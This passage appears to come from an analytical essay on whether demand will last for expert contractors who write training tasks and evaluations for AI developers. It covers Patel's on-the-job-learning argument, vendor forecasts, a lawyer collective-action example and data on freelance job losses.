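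Much harder tests already exist. The best model scores 54.6% on OpenWorldEngineer, a set of long engineering and research problems listed on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Agents still fail to match people on more than four fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### A model that learns on the job

Many contractors say they already get little or no work. One well-paid contractor quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* expects never to earn as much again. These accounts are good evidence that the work is insecure but weak evidence that demand is falling, because a developer that stops one project may be starting another with different people.

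In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more fundamental reason to expect this work to decline. People learn on the job, from a colleague's remark or their own mistakes, without first rehearsing every program they might use. If models soon learn the same way, paying experts to build in each skill beforehand will be pointless. Otherwise, the experts will keep their work, but AI that can do most jobs isn't close.

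One reply is that it costs less to train a model once than to have each copy learn the same skill separately. Foody makes much the same case for turning a variable cost into a fixed one. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular workplace. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a new training set for each small task in each laboratory would cost more than it saved. The same objection applies to Mercor's plan to sell training to individual companies.

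Another reply is that developers need this training only to produce an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn on the job. In 2025 Patel found this implausible, pointing out that an AI researcher wouldn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills. At the time he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

Patel has since changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. Together, his views suggest that demand for expert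 tasks could stay high for a few years and then end quickly.

A model that learned on the job would still need someone to tell it when it was wrong. But a lawyer who corrects a model's lease memo at work does so as part of an existing job, not as a contractor whom a vendor pays by the task. Foody predicted in a 2025 essay that models will eventually learn from results such as pupils' test scores and completed sales, but that people will still have to guide them along the way.

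Developers and employers would also want tests of what a model had learned. That market looks much smaller, since one seller estimated that there were 10 to 20 requests for training for every request for measurement. If only the measurement work remained, the 1.8 million hours in the example would fall to between 86,000 and 164,000.

### Why vendors expect demand to continue

Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that models would quickly automate perhaps 50% to 75% of what experts do, then struggle with the last 25% for a very long time. He wouldn't be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years, either in their own jobs or through Mercor. He argued that cheaper software would create demand for much more software, and so for more engineers, but conceded that the world may need only a limited amount of accounting or customer support.

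In February 2026 Foody also said that Mercor would increase its number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude", according to Advisor Perspectives. Mercor gave its weekly workforce as about 30,000 at the time, so an increase of even two orders of magnitude would mean three million people. In October it was still giving roughly the same number. The company may not have updated the figure, but there is no public sign yet of growth on the scale Foody described.

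Lord argues that better coding agents have increased demand for hard software tasks, because each new generation of models has new limits that a developer must find. Edwin Chen of Surge made a similar case on Lenny's Podcast in December 2025. He thought models might automate 80% of a typical software engineer's job within a year or two, but would then need several more years to reach 90% and several more to reach 99%.

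All three run companies that sell this work, and investors value those companies on the assumption that sales will keep growing. Their revenue grew quickly in 2026, as it would have under either account. Developers still building up their collections of evaluations buy the most just before growth slows, and Patel's argument also implies heavy spending until models can learn for themselves.

Mathematics and coding are a better guide, because developers trained models on them first. The evidence from coding supports Lord's view. Barber and Denain found that coding was still a major source of demand, and that tasks had grown from fixing one bug to working across a code editor, GitHub and a project tracker. Mathematics looks closer to the future Patel describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians,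 and the model has helped solve previously unsolved problems. When experts can't write a problem that the model fails, developers have nothing left to commission, however quickly old tasks wear out. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees already thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking.

Lambert, who doesn't sell tasks, describes benchmarks as consumable and says that every era of testing has ended in saturation. Each time, people have written harder tests, but the questions have come from different sources. They first came from the internet, then from graduate students and professors, and now from professionals, who average 14 years of experience in the case of GDPval. Total hours could hold steady while any one contractor's work disappears, because the next tasks need somebody more specialised.

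### One expert's refusal

Katya was a freelance reporter who retrained in content marketing, and AI then took over much of that work. She told a reporter, whose account 凤凰网 published in Chinese, that she had lost a job to ChatGPT and was now being invited to train a model to do that job in the worst way imaginable. She accepted because she needed the money.

The calculation is similar for people who still have careers to protect. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 lease tasks would reduce the fees of 100,000 property lawyers by $50 million a year, or $500 each. The vendor pays $670 per task and offers one lawyer ten tasks.

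| | If this lawyer accepts | If this lawyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for ten tasks | $6,700 | $0 |
| Delay to the model | None | One day, while the vendor finds somebody else |
| Fees the whole profession keeps because of the delay | $0 | About $137,000 |
| This lawyer's share of those fees | $0 | $1.37 |

Each lawyer does better by accepting, whatever the others do. Yet the profession receives $670,000 once and loses $50 million every year. The numbers are invented, but the result would hold even if they changed a lot, because each lawyer who accepts keeps the pay, while the loss is spread across the profession. If one lawyer refused, a vendor with a long list of applicants might find a replacement without delay.

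Shopkeepers and other clients would save much of the money that lawyers lose, and some people who couldn't afford a lawyer would get advice for the first time, so the loss to lawyers isn't a loss to society. A lawyer might reasonably take the work because of these benefits. The arithmetic explains only why someone who thinks the outcome is bad for their profession may still help bring it about.

*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, models a closely related problem, in which people sell personal data to a platform. One person's data also reveal something about others who resemble them, so the others' data become less valuable and the price falls. People then sell more than is good for them as a group. A lawyer's rubric similarly contains a good deal of what other lawyers know, but writing it takes hours, so pay can't fall much below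 what the lawyer could earn elsewhere.

Refusal has more effect in a small speciality. If a developer needs several hundred experts in a field that has only a few hundred, a dozen refusals could matter, and a group that size can organise more easily. But the developer could still turn to experts in other countries, published records or model-written tasks. Experts also find it harder to keep refusing when their colleagues include laid-off professionals and jobless graduates, who have little left to lose by taking the work.

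Professions can instead bargain over how employers use trained models. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the film studios, AI can't be credited as a writer and studios can't require writers to use it. Those terms protect screenwriters even if some of them train models, but this approach works only where a union already bargains with employers.

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is a rare study of workers whose skill trained a system that their colleagues then used. It covers about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company, roughly 1,600 of whom received an assistant trained on past conversations, especially those of the best agents. The assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 14% on average and by 34% for new or less skilled agents, but the best agents gained very little. It also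 made the best agents' skill less distinctive, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether those agents should be paid for what it learned from them. The assistant didn't replace anyone during the study, and fewer agents quit.

### Who has lost work so far

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from freelance marketplaces, where a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post a job. 虎嗅网 reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole.

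Some freelancers gained. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65%. But clients asked for expert-level experience on nearly half of the AI-related IT projects, so these offered little to beginners who had lost small jobs. Postings can also fall because clients move to another site or have less to spend.

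Research on employment as a whole is more mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. Both studies predate most of the 2026 gains on professional tests.

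None of this research isolates the effect of expert-written evaluations. Katya lost her work to a chatbot trained mainly on existing text and ratings, before rubrics became common. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to compare occupations for which developers bought many training tasks with similar occupations for which they bought few, but developers keep those purchases secret.
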